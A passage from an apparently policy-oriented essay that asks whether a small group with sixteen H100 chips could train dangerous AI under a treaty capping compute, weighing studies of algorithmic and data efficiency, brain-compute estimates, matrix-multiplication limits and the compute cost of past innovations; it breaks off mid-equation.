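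The sensitivity tests support his point. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues have also revised their total repeatedly, and the paper's abstract still gives 6,930-fold while the body gives 3,360-fold. They concede that few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

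The study may underestimate the share of the gains that came from small improvements. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the study never tested, including the Muon optimiser, which he credits with a twofold gain on its own. A co-author replied that the study covers only 2012 to 2023 and that most of these techniques came after that. That is a fair defence, but nobody has done the same accounting for the later years, when language models improved most.

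On the other hand, the saving from mixture-of-experts models probably grows with scale, although the paper counts it as the same at any size. These models save operations by sending each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at a factor of two. Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute, though they disagree about the amount. One finds a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other finds a factor of 20 at only 10^20 FLOP.

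Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning, which most recent progress depends on, is scale-dependent. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. The evidence for scale dependence is only suggestive, and a small group could get around the problem by starting from an open-weight model.

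### Better data

All of this measures loss on a fixed body of text, which leaves out improvements to the text itself. Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of such improvements in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using different combinations of the two, such as an old recipe and new text, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Because the training text differed, they couldn't compare losses, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

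Newer training text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and newer training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects hardly interact, so a developer can benefit from the better text without using the better recipe. Together they give a reduction of about 44-fold, or 1.9× a year. This is close to the rates Gundlach found in the NanoGPT speedrun and well below the headline estimates.

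The training text changed a great deal in that time. The 2019 collection, a copy of GPT-2's training data, consists of about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest collections start from scrapes of the whole web and keep the pages that a trained filter scores as likely to improve a model.

This is the kind of gain a small group could use most easily. The collections are free to download, and a run of 10^19 FLOP takes sixteen H100s less than half an hour, so the group could repeat the experiment. Patel and Han also expect better filtering to matter less for very large models, which have room for mediocre text and need so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. A small group wouldn't have that problem, because at twenty tokens per parameter, a year on sixteen H100s is enough to train a model of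 about 40 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens, a small part of what public collections hold. Unlike the transformer, which favours whoever has the most chips, careful filtering may therefore favour a small group.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think it mainly made very large runs possible, because as models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips wait for one another. A technique that prevents these problems may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP, so their experiment does not capture its benefit, and it would also be of little use to someone with two servers.

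Gundlach doubts that better text explains this much. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same small collection many times, and he thinks much of the apparent gain comes from having enough text to train on each page only once. He suspects that text quality alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4. Whether the gain comes from more text or better text hardly matters for a small group, since it can download a large collection as easily as a good one.

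It is harder to tell how much of a gain from data is general ability. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, remarks that Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, probably knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. Nobody tests for such knowledge, nor should they, so some of the measured efficiency gain comes from models no longer learning things that tests don't measure. A developer can gain efficiency this way only once for each useless thing it drops from the data.

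The most valuable data also isn't public, and a small group couldn't afford to buy it. Beren puts the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers.

### What companies know that outsiders don't

Data of this kind is one form of proprietary technique. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such techniques are worth. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Then they fitted one equation to all of them:

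ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures methods that everybody shares. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute. The remainder is particular to each model.

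Dividing a term by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an efficiency gain. The period term for the newest models is 0.692, so shared progress raised efficiency about 7.5-fold (10^(0.692/0.789)) in roughly two years. Microsoft's term is 1.407, which makes its models about 61 times as efficient as those of small developers. DeepSeek's models are only 2.3 times as efficient. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

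At the frontier, compute has mattered far more than these efficiency gains. Mertens and colleagues compare the best model at the start of the period they studied, Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to training compute, which they summarize as 80 to 90%. The log-odds of a right answer rose by 2.5 from the first model to the second. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company techniques 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3.

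The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too high. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6, or 4×10^27 FLOP, using a figure from a website that guesses at numbers companies don't disclose. That would be eight times the compute of Grok 4 and four times that of GPT-6 Astra, which came out much later. The conclusion still seems to hold. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, and the rest of the equation stays the same, compute still contributes 2.2 of the 2.5. The researchers also repeated the analysis without any figures from that website and got the same pattern.

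A more serious limit is that the sample ends just as models that reason at length before answering were becoming dominant, and it leaves those models out. Ho noted in early 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its leading models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is consistent with this. Compute may well explain less of the performance of frontier models now than it did in 2025.

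Technique matters much more below the frontier, where a small group would have to work. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on the exam, after correcting for lucky guesses. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold in about two years, or nearly 8,000-fold with minor developers included.

These savings depended partly on compute used to train other models. The model at the end of the 50-fold fall is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained to imitate the original. Minitron's compute figure covers the retraining but not the training of the original. Microsoft's high score is probably due to its small models, which learned largely from text written by stronger models. The 15% threshold is also very low. No model in the sample reached the frontier of its day with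 a small fraction of the usual compute, which is what a small group would have to do.

The factor of 61 also shouldn't be compared with the 2,500-fold gap, because it measures Microsoft against weak developers. OpenAI's models are about ten times as efficient as those developers' models, although that estimate is very imprecise. A group that learned all of Microsoft's techniques would therefore gain about sixfold on OpenAI, which would still leave a gap of around 400-fold.

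### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes sorts the past improvements in language models into five kinds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixture-of-experts, better optimisers | Under 10× since 2018, not counting the transformer |
| Longer context | Storing less about each word already read | Probably very important, no figure |
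| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster attention code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, then a ceiling |
| Data | Filtering, expert-written examples, distillation | Large, no figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human ratings, long reasoning, tools | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

He thinks people often count the third kind twice. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then work out how to get back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, but an outsider sees a larger cluster running at the same 60%. A commenter's figures support him. Large training runs used about 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and mostly around 40% in 2024,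 despite years of work. A small group with two servers never has this problem, so it has nothing to gain from the solution.

Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in three hours on eight H100s, for $73. By Karpathy's estimate GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019, on 32 of Google's chips for a week. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests it might consist of:

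6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (hardware tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

He chose these guesses to fit the total, so the match alone doesn't prove them right. But they do show that the factor of 600 can be explained without a mysterious source of progress. A treaty that counts chips already accounts for the first factor, since it counts faster chips for more. Hardware tuning saves time and money but doesn't reduce the number of operations. That leaves factors of 5 and 8, which together make a 40-fold efficiency gain in seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

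Counting operations directly gives a somewhat larger number. Three hours on eight H100s is about 3.5×10^19 FLOP. For GPT-2, Gundlach quotes an Epoch AI calculation of about 1.9×10^21, some 55 times as much. But any figure for GPT-2 is uncertain. Bhatia's is 5×10^21. Gundlach notes that published claims about how many times OpenAI ran the model through its training text range from 12 to 100, and he thinks the compute could easily be three times higher or lower.

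Nanochat is the clearest case of one person repeating a frontier company's work on hardware that would escape detection under any treaty. The repeat came seven years after the original, GPT-2, and by then the frontier had moved to GPT-6. Much of the saving came from using text that other people had paid to collect and filter.

One of Byrnes's critics thought he gave methods too little credit and pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. Gopher matched the score of two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, and DeepMind's paper described no technique that would obviously explain it. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about twenty times as much text from books. Both explanations fit the result, so neither of them can show which is correct. If Byrnes is right, Gopher's apparent algorithmic advantage came from DeepMind's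 large private collection of books.

### Measuring gains at fixed compute

Companies track their own efficiency, and some of their gains are rumoured to be around 10× a year. If past gains depended on training runs growing, a treaty's designers would need to discount that number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works out a correction. Davidson is concerned with whether AI research could speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips, but a treaty that stops training runs from growing raises the same problem.

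In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 FLOP and better methods in 2026. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods implies that matching the new model with them would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The company divides 10^26 by 3×10^25 and reports a gain of about 3.3. But some of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was bigger. To exclude that part, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

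The correction is modest because the run only tripled in size. It would be much larger if someone measured a method years after its discovery. In another of Davidson's made-up cases, mixture-of-experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in one 100,000 times bigger. He guesses that companies measure every few months, which would make their internal figures only slightly too high for a world where compute stays constant.

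For a small group, the correction must go further than Davidson's, because the group has to scale a method down from the frontier's compute to its own. Suppose a company finds a method that makes a run the size of Grok 4 10 times more efficient, and the method's advantage grows with compute as steeply as the transformer's did. With 2,500 times less compute, the advantage would be about twenty times smaller, making the method half as efficient as the one the group already uses. A method that works equally well at every scale would keep its full 10-fold gain. A company's internal figures are therefore a poor guide to what a group could do with sixteen chips unless the company also tests its methods at around 2×10^23 FLOP, and no company has published such a test.

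### What each view can take from this

Those who expect a compact insight can point out that one idea, the transformer, accounts for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If the curves hold, an equally good idea would be enough for sixteen chips. But the transformer's success is weak evidence of how often such ideas turn up. It was the only change of its size between 2012 and 2023, even though thousands of researchers were looking for the next one. These studies also don't bear on Byrnes's brain-like AI, since every model in them learns from large amounts of text.

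Sutton and Hanson both believe in scale, but the record supports Sutton more, because the most important change was the one that made the best use of more computation. Hanson's case is weaker because the many small improvements to the learning method add up to very little in Gundlach's experiments. Data may support part of his case, since better training text comes from years of scraping, filtering and paying experts rather than from a single discovery. Neither can conclude that a small group is harmless just because the gains depend on scale, since the group already operates at a large enough scale to benefit from them.

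Barnett's warning about steady gains is somewhat less urgent because so much of the measured progress came from larger training runs. Forethought concludes that a firm cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the draft treaty assumes, with less need to restrict research. The studies at small, fixed scales suggest gains of roughly 1.6× to 2.2× a year, but if scale-dependent methods keep improving up to 2×10^23 FLOP, the rate that matters for a small group is higher.

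## How little computing a mind might need

Past gains in training language models can't show how little computation a different learning method could need. The human brain is the only working example of such a method that reaches human ability, and it learns a language, some mathematics and a profession in a few decades. A finite amount of computation is therefore enough to learn these things, and if that amount fits on sixteen H100s, a method that evades chip monitoring is at least physically possible.

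### Counting a brain's operations

Joe Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do. He summarised the results in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The method he trusts most counts signals between nerve cells. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each neuron sends out an electrical pulse, called a spike, between once every ten seconds and once a second, which is a lower rate than many earlier estimates assumed. So:

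10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

10^13 to 10^15 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

One FLOP per signal covers a simple model in which each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and the factor of 100 leaves room for complications. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes between 100 and a million FLOP per second for each of 10^11 neurons, which gives the same range. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits in the range too, because many of the processes behind it are slow, but he is less sure of this.

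He also tried three other approaches:

| Approach | Starting point | FLOP per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one part, then scale up | A simple model of the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| | An image-recognition network | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
| Physical limits | The energy a computer must spend to erase a bit | At most about 7×10^21 |
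| Communication | How fast the brain moves information around | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3×10^17 |

The image-recognition figures show how rough these estimates are. A good network of the time needed 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate would take 10^10 FLOP per second. Carlsmith then made what he calls "very made-up" guesses about what share of the brain does this job and how much more compute a network would need to do it as well as a person. His least demanding guesses put the whole brain at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, his middle ones at 10^15 to 10^16, and his most demanding ones at up to 3×10^17.

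Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Both judgements assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He is estimating how much computing would be enough, and a better design might need far less. He finds the reasons for thinking his range too high more convincing than the reasons for thinking it too low.

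### Whether one gaming card could run a mind

Byrnes gives a lower estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from early 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card, could run a mind as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumes that people already know how to build such a mind and have had about three years to make it efficient.

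Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and picks the lower numbers, 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per signal. He cites a study of cells in the cortex in which a neuron's branches seem to do little more than combine their inputs with simple ANDs and ORs. Because simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever method they carry out, he would then divide by about another 100, though he doesn't justify that figure. Similarly, a laptop takes thousands of times longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Byrnes therefore regards 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound, and an RTX 4090 graphics card performs about 8×10^13.

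His best illustration is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt to imitate it perfectly could barely run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC, whereas cruder imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. But the cruder programs needed special fixes for some games, and their programmers had a working console to compare them with. Nobody yet knows which details of a neuron are minor enough to leave out.

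Yudkowsky's guess that a mind could run on a home computer from 1995 implies roughly 10^8 operations per second, a million times below Byrnes's bound. Byrnes knows of no written argument for this guess, or for the still lower estimate of a 286 chip. One critic of the lower estimate pointed out that a 286 couldn't perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed.

The weakest part of the estimates is how much each cell computes. Carlsmith mentions a study that needed a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. If every neuron required that much detail, the brain's total would be about 10^21 FLOP per second. Simulating its molecules in real time might take 4×10^29 FLOP per second. Most experts he spoke to thought far less would do, but he notes that neuroscientists can't reliably measure what a neuron does with its inputs while an animal is behaving.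 They also don't know what most circuits are for, so it is hard to tell which details can be left out.

Memory is a separate constraint. If every synapse stores a number, a brain holds tens or hundreds of terabytes. Byrnes first argued that an adult's knowledge would compress to about 10 gigabytes, partly because that equals 100 bits a second for 25 years, which he thought generous. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much fits easily in the 1.28 terabytes on sixteen H100s but not in the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090, though he stands by his 75%.

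A mind may need much more memory while it is learning than it does afterward. Byrnes came to think that a learner uses most of its memory to store a vast number of tentative hypotheses, nearly all false, until evidence supports a few of them. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both brains and graphics chips, puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, eight times what sixteen H100s can hold. He told Byrnes that the memory needed to train a human-level AI would alone require around 1,000 GPUs. If he is right, a small group would be limited by memory long before it was limited by processing speed.

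### Thirty years on sixteen chips

To estimate training compute from a brain, multiply its rate by the time it spends learning. Thirty years is about 9.5×10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second:

10^15 × 9.5×10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Sixteen H100s at 40% use perform 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second. They would get through those thirty years of a person's life in roughly five years.

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Where the rate comes from | Thirty years (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
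|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's count | 10^22 | 18 days |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 10^23 | 6 months |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's count | 10^26 | 500 years |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith gives under 10% to needing more | 10^30 | 5 million years |

The limit of sixteen chips falls in the middle of the plausible range. In the first two rows, a group with the right method could finish within a year and have time to try again. At the central figure it would need five years, or about two and a half with 8-bit arithmetic. The brain is evidence that the limit is too high unless the true figure is above about 10^16.

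Training today's models takes far more computation than this. By the central estimate, GPT-4 took about 20 lifetimes' worth of operations, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 1,000. The extra compute had some benefit, since these models store more facts than any person knows, but the comparison suggests that there could be a way to learn with much less compute.

The group would also have to supply a lifetime's experience along with the compute. To fit thirty years of experience into five, it would have to supply it at six times normal speed, using recordings or simulated worlds, because a robot can't handle real objects faster than they move. At the central figure, the result would be one mind of roughly human ability, running six times as fast as a person. That isn't yet a superintelligence, and the brain offers no direct evidence of how much more compute a superintelligence would need.

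The calculation also assumes that AI, like a brain, would need little compute to learn compared with what it needs to think. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. At that ratio, a mind that ran at 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 10^31 FLOP of training, which would take sixteen H100s about 50 million years.

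Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. People's skills tend to level off well before they die, so he doubts some people's view that a brain is large enough to keep improving for millions of years and that human learning seems to need little computing only because people die first. He adds that the ratio may matter less to governments than it seems to, because somebody would eventually leak the trained parameters of any such mind, and many groups could then run and modify it without paying for the training.

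### The bill for evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast of AI progress on such biological comparisons, which she called anchors. Her lifetime anchor is the total calculated above for one brain learning from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP. Her evolution anchor is about 10^41 FLOP, the total for every nervous system in the history of animal life.

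The factor of 10^17 between them comes from the number of animals and the length of time. Nervous systems have existed for more than half a billion years, or about 2×10^16 seconds. A total of 10^41 FLOP is therefore 5×10^24 per second for all the animals alive at any moment, most of them tiny. That is as much computing as five billion human brains do. Sixteen H100s would need 5×10^17 years to reach the 10^41 total. Cotra put most of her weight on estimates between the two. These assume a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and are based on how much training a network of that size would need with current methods.

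The evolution anchor counts the computation it took to find the brain's design by blind search, while the lifetime anchor counts the computation it takes to use that design once somebody has it. If a method became public, each group that copied it would need only the lifetime amount.

An AI without the settings that evolution gave the infant brain might learn slowly or not at all, so developers might have to find those settings again. Byrnes expects a small team to do this by trial and error, but at the central estimate one full trial takes five years on sixteen chips. The team would have to search on much smaller systems and hope that the settings still worked in a large one.

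### What the material contributes

All these estimates depend on a chip being able to replace each signal in the brain with a few arithmetic operations. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the brain uses little energy largely because of what it is made of. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description accounts for everything the system is known to do, and engineers could feasibly run that description on a very different material. She thinks brains probably don't meet this test, whereas software does because engineers designed digital computers so that the material wouldn't matter.

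Her argument starts from the tight energy limits that evolution worked under. The way to signal with the least energy is to use every property a material already has. Suppose two people send messages by moving one arm. If they agree on only two positions, up and down, each signal carries one bit. If they use every angle they can tell apart, each signal carries much more, but the code now depends on how an arm moves, so they couldn't transfer it to another medium, such as a candle. She argues that evolution had to exploit cells in this way. Most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, and neurons use spikes, which take more energy, for messages that must travel far or arrive on time. A computer would have to simulate the chemistry that happens naturally in a cell. Existing simulations of it need so much computing power that nobody can scale them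 up even to the circuit behind one mental task.

If she is right, counting spikes misses much of what a brain computes, and the true figure could be well above 10^17. But her argument is about energy and materials, and a small group under a chip limit still has plenty of energy. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a brain. She also grants that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail matters, and cites a very simplified model of the cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

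Her test is also stricter than any a dangerous AI would have to pass, because it requires a copy to reproduce every known mental capacity of a brain. Language models write software and prove theorems on ordinary silicon without reproducing any of the brain's chemistry. But training the largest of them took hundreds of times as much computing as the central lifetime figure, which does fit her view.

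### Whether the brain is close to a limit

Cannell argues from physics for a similar conclusion about efficiency. He claims that the brain offers about the best combination of speed, energy use and memory bandwidth that physics allows, a view Gietelink Oldenziel calls radical in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. A brain this close to the physical limit could still improve in one respect, but only by getting worse in another, as a bigger wing gives an aeroplane more lift but also more drag.

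In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, Cannell responds to Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell assumes the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules per operation. A millionth of that is 10^-19 joules, a little under one electronvolt. Each operation involves reading a stored value, multiplying by it and writing a result, and he calculates that an ordinary computer couldn't do this reliably on so little energy. Exotic machines that avoid erasing information might, but they would be slow, bulky or fragile.

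Byrnes doubts that energy use reveals much about computation. A nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike, but this only moves information and computes nothing. He also thinks that the cerebellum, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons, exists largely to make up for how slowly nerves conduct signals, a problem that chips don't have. Yudkowsky argued that a good designer could use shortcuts that evolution couldn't, because a chip can perform a billion steps one after another in a second and a neuron only about a hundred. Cannell replied that a chip working through steps one at a time leaves nearly all of its 100 billion transistors idle, which is why AI moved to GPUs.

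Even if Cannell is right about energy, treaty limits apply to chips and operations, and a brain could use very little energy per operation while still performing far more operations than a better method would need. His separate argument against better methods is less precise. He points out that evolution tried out nervous systems for half a billion years and reached similar designs in several distant lineages, and that AI researchers then arrived at much the same design. He says he has found room for improvement by perhaps a few factors of ten, but expects developers to use up much of that just to reach powerful AI.

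Christiano pointed out that a program that plays chess far better than any person needs less computing than an insect's brain, although people once thought chess used all of a player's intelligence. The human brain is probably better suited to science than to chess, but nobody knows by how much, and Christiano found it conceivable that a mind the size of a crow's, designed for science, would beat human scientists. Cannell answers that a small network can learn a game like Go completely, while larger networks keep doing better in the real world. One of his readers objected that AI also beat people at Dota 2, a video game much more complicated than Go. Another asked how the brain could be near its limit when Einstein did so much more for science than an average person with a brain of about the same size. Cannell thinks fame exaggerates such differences, and notes that none of the 100 billion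 people who have lived was ten times as capable as von Neumann.

Cannell's own estimates suggest that chip monitoring would offer little protection. Because GPUs are much slower at fetching stored values than at arithmetic, he equates the brain's 10^14 operations with perhaps 10^16 on a GPU, and estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Needing that much computation would seriously hinder the sudden takeoff he was arguing against, in which an AI retrains itself within days. But sixteen H100s could complete the low end in five years, if the group can solve the memory problem.

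### A limit from mathematics

Brains can show that a given amount of computing is enough for a mind, but not that a mind needs that much. A mathematical proof can sometimes set a minimum, and in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of one for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the compute in training a neural network. Matrices are tables of numbers, and networks store their parameters in them. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n^3 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to fall to 2 eventually.

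OpenAI's proof puts it at exactly 9/4 instead. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the two halves of the result: an October preprint showing that 9/4 is attainable, and the November argument that no method can go lower. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, while the minimum for each particular size of matrix comes from the written proof alone. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), extended the October result to every number system in which division works. For matrices of 10,000 by 10,000, about the size in a large language model, the numbers would be as follows if the methods had no hidden costs:

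| Method | Multiplications | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10^12 | None |
| Strassen's | 1.7×10^11 | 6-fold |
| Exponent of 9/4 | 10^9 | 1,000-fold |
| Minimum in OpenAI's written proof, n^(9/4) / 2 | 5×10^8 | 2,000-fold |

A 1,000-fold saving would shrink the 2,500-fold gap between a small group and Grok 4 to a factor of 2.5, without any new idea about learning.

The hidden overhead rules this out. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit version of the 9/4 method that works like Strassen's. Strassen cut each matrix into a 2-by-2 grid of blocks, found a way to multiply the grids with seven block products instead of eight, and multiplied the blocks the same way. Pass uses a v-by-v grid and only slightly more than v^(9/4) block products, but v has to be so large that he calls the algorithm "galactic". It saves nothing for matrices with 10,000 rows,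 and a rough calculation from the conditions in his proof suggests that it beats the ordinary method only above 10^60 rows, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth (about 10^50).

Somebody may still find a practical method that gets closer to the minimum, since nobody has proved that the hidden overhead must be large. However, OpenAI's minimum would limit the reduction in multiplications to 2,000-fold for exact products of arbitrary matrices of this size. The minimum doesn't apply to approximate answers or to matrices with a helpful structure, such as those that are mostly zeros.

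It also doesn't apply to a learning method that avoids large matrices. A conventional network multiplies by every parameter for every token. In a brain, at the firing rates Carlsmith gives, a typical synapse carries a signal at most once a second and can otherwise stay idle. A program that worked the same way could skip most of the multiplications. But a small group would have to run it on GPUs, which are designed for full matrices, and might lose much of the benefit.

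## Whether a small group could find the method

Even if a method could train a superintelligence on sixteen H100s, it might be impossible to find with only that much hardware. Evolution used about 10^17 times as much computation to find the brain's design as one brain uses to learn. Researchers search much less blindly than evolution did, but most of what they try fails, and each failure would leave a small group with less compute for its final run.

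### What past discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first attempt to put numbers on the search. He took two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that their developers had used, including some inherited from earlier versions. For each one he went back to the original paper and added up the FLOP behind every model the researchers had trained for it. Here are some of his figures, with the time sixteen H100s would need at 40% use:

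| Innovation | What it does | FLOP for the published experiments | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into common word fragments | 9×10^18 | 23 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Compares all the words in a passage at once | 4×10^19 | 1.7 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes the same comparison with less memory traffic | 6×10^20 | 27 hours |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Stores less about each word already read | 1.9×10^21 | 3.5 days |
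| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against training text | 1.05×10^23 | 6 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9×10^23 | 1.9 years |

Multi-token prediction took the most compute of the 36. Nine took almost none, mostly because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result. Twenty-five of the 36, including those nine, would each take less than three weeks on sixteen H100s, and the other eleven would each take between four months and two years. The published experiments for all 36 used about 1.5×10^24 FLOP in total, which is a little over seven years on sixteen H100s, or 7% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

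Barnett estimates that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He thinks these figures overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers could run their hardware for longer or waste less of it. The hardware cap also mostly blocks innovations that a group with two servers hardly needs. Nine innovations on the list took more than eight H100s, and most of those are ways to spread one training run over hundreds of chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

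His figures count only the experiments that researchers reported, so they exclude the failures and most of the later work showing that an innovation still helped in large models. If the failures used nine times as much compute as the reported experiments, the whole list would take about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, or more than 70 years on sixteen chips. But a group wouldn't have to repeat the whole list, since all of it is public. The catalogue also covers only pretraining methods that open developers disclosed, while the largest companies keep their best methods secret.

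Algorithmic innovations have been getting more expensive to develop. Among those that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, or five years on sixteen H100s. The ideas that take little compute to develop may be running out, in which case small groups are losing their chance. Or researchers with bigger clusters may be running bigger experiments because they can. Barnett found that innovations took more compute when their inventors had more hardware, which fits both explanations. He expects that researchers short of chips would learn to test ideas at smaller scales and give up on bad ones sooner.

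The transformer is among the cheapest entries on the list, yet it accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. So the cost of finding an idea seems to be a poor guide to its value. This is the most encouraging fact in the data for anyone hoping to find a compact insight on a small budget. But it is one case out of 36, and none of the 36 came close to a 2,500-fold saving at the scale where its inventors tested it.

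### Whether thought can replace experiments

A group that is short of chips could try to compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, a number usually written σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it for AI research. They assume that research output F depends on research compute K and research labour L as follows:

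F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

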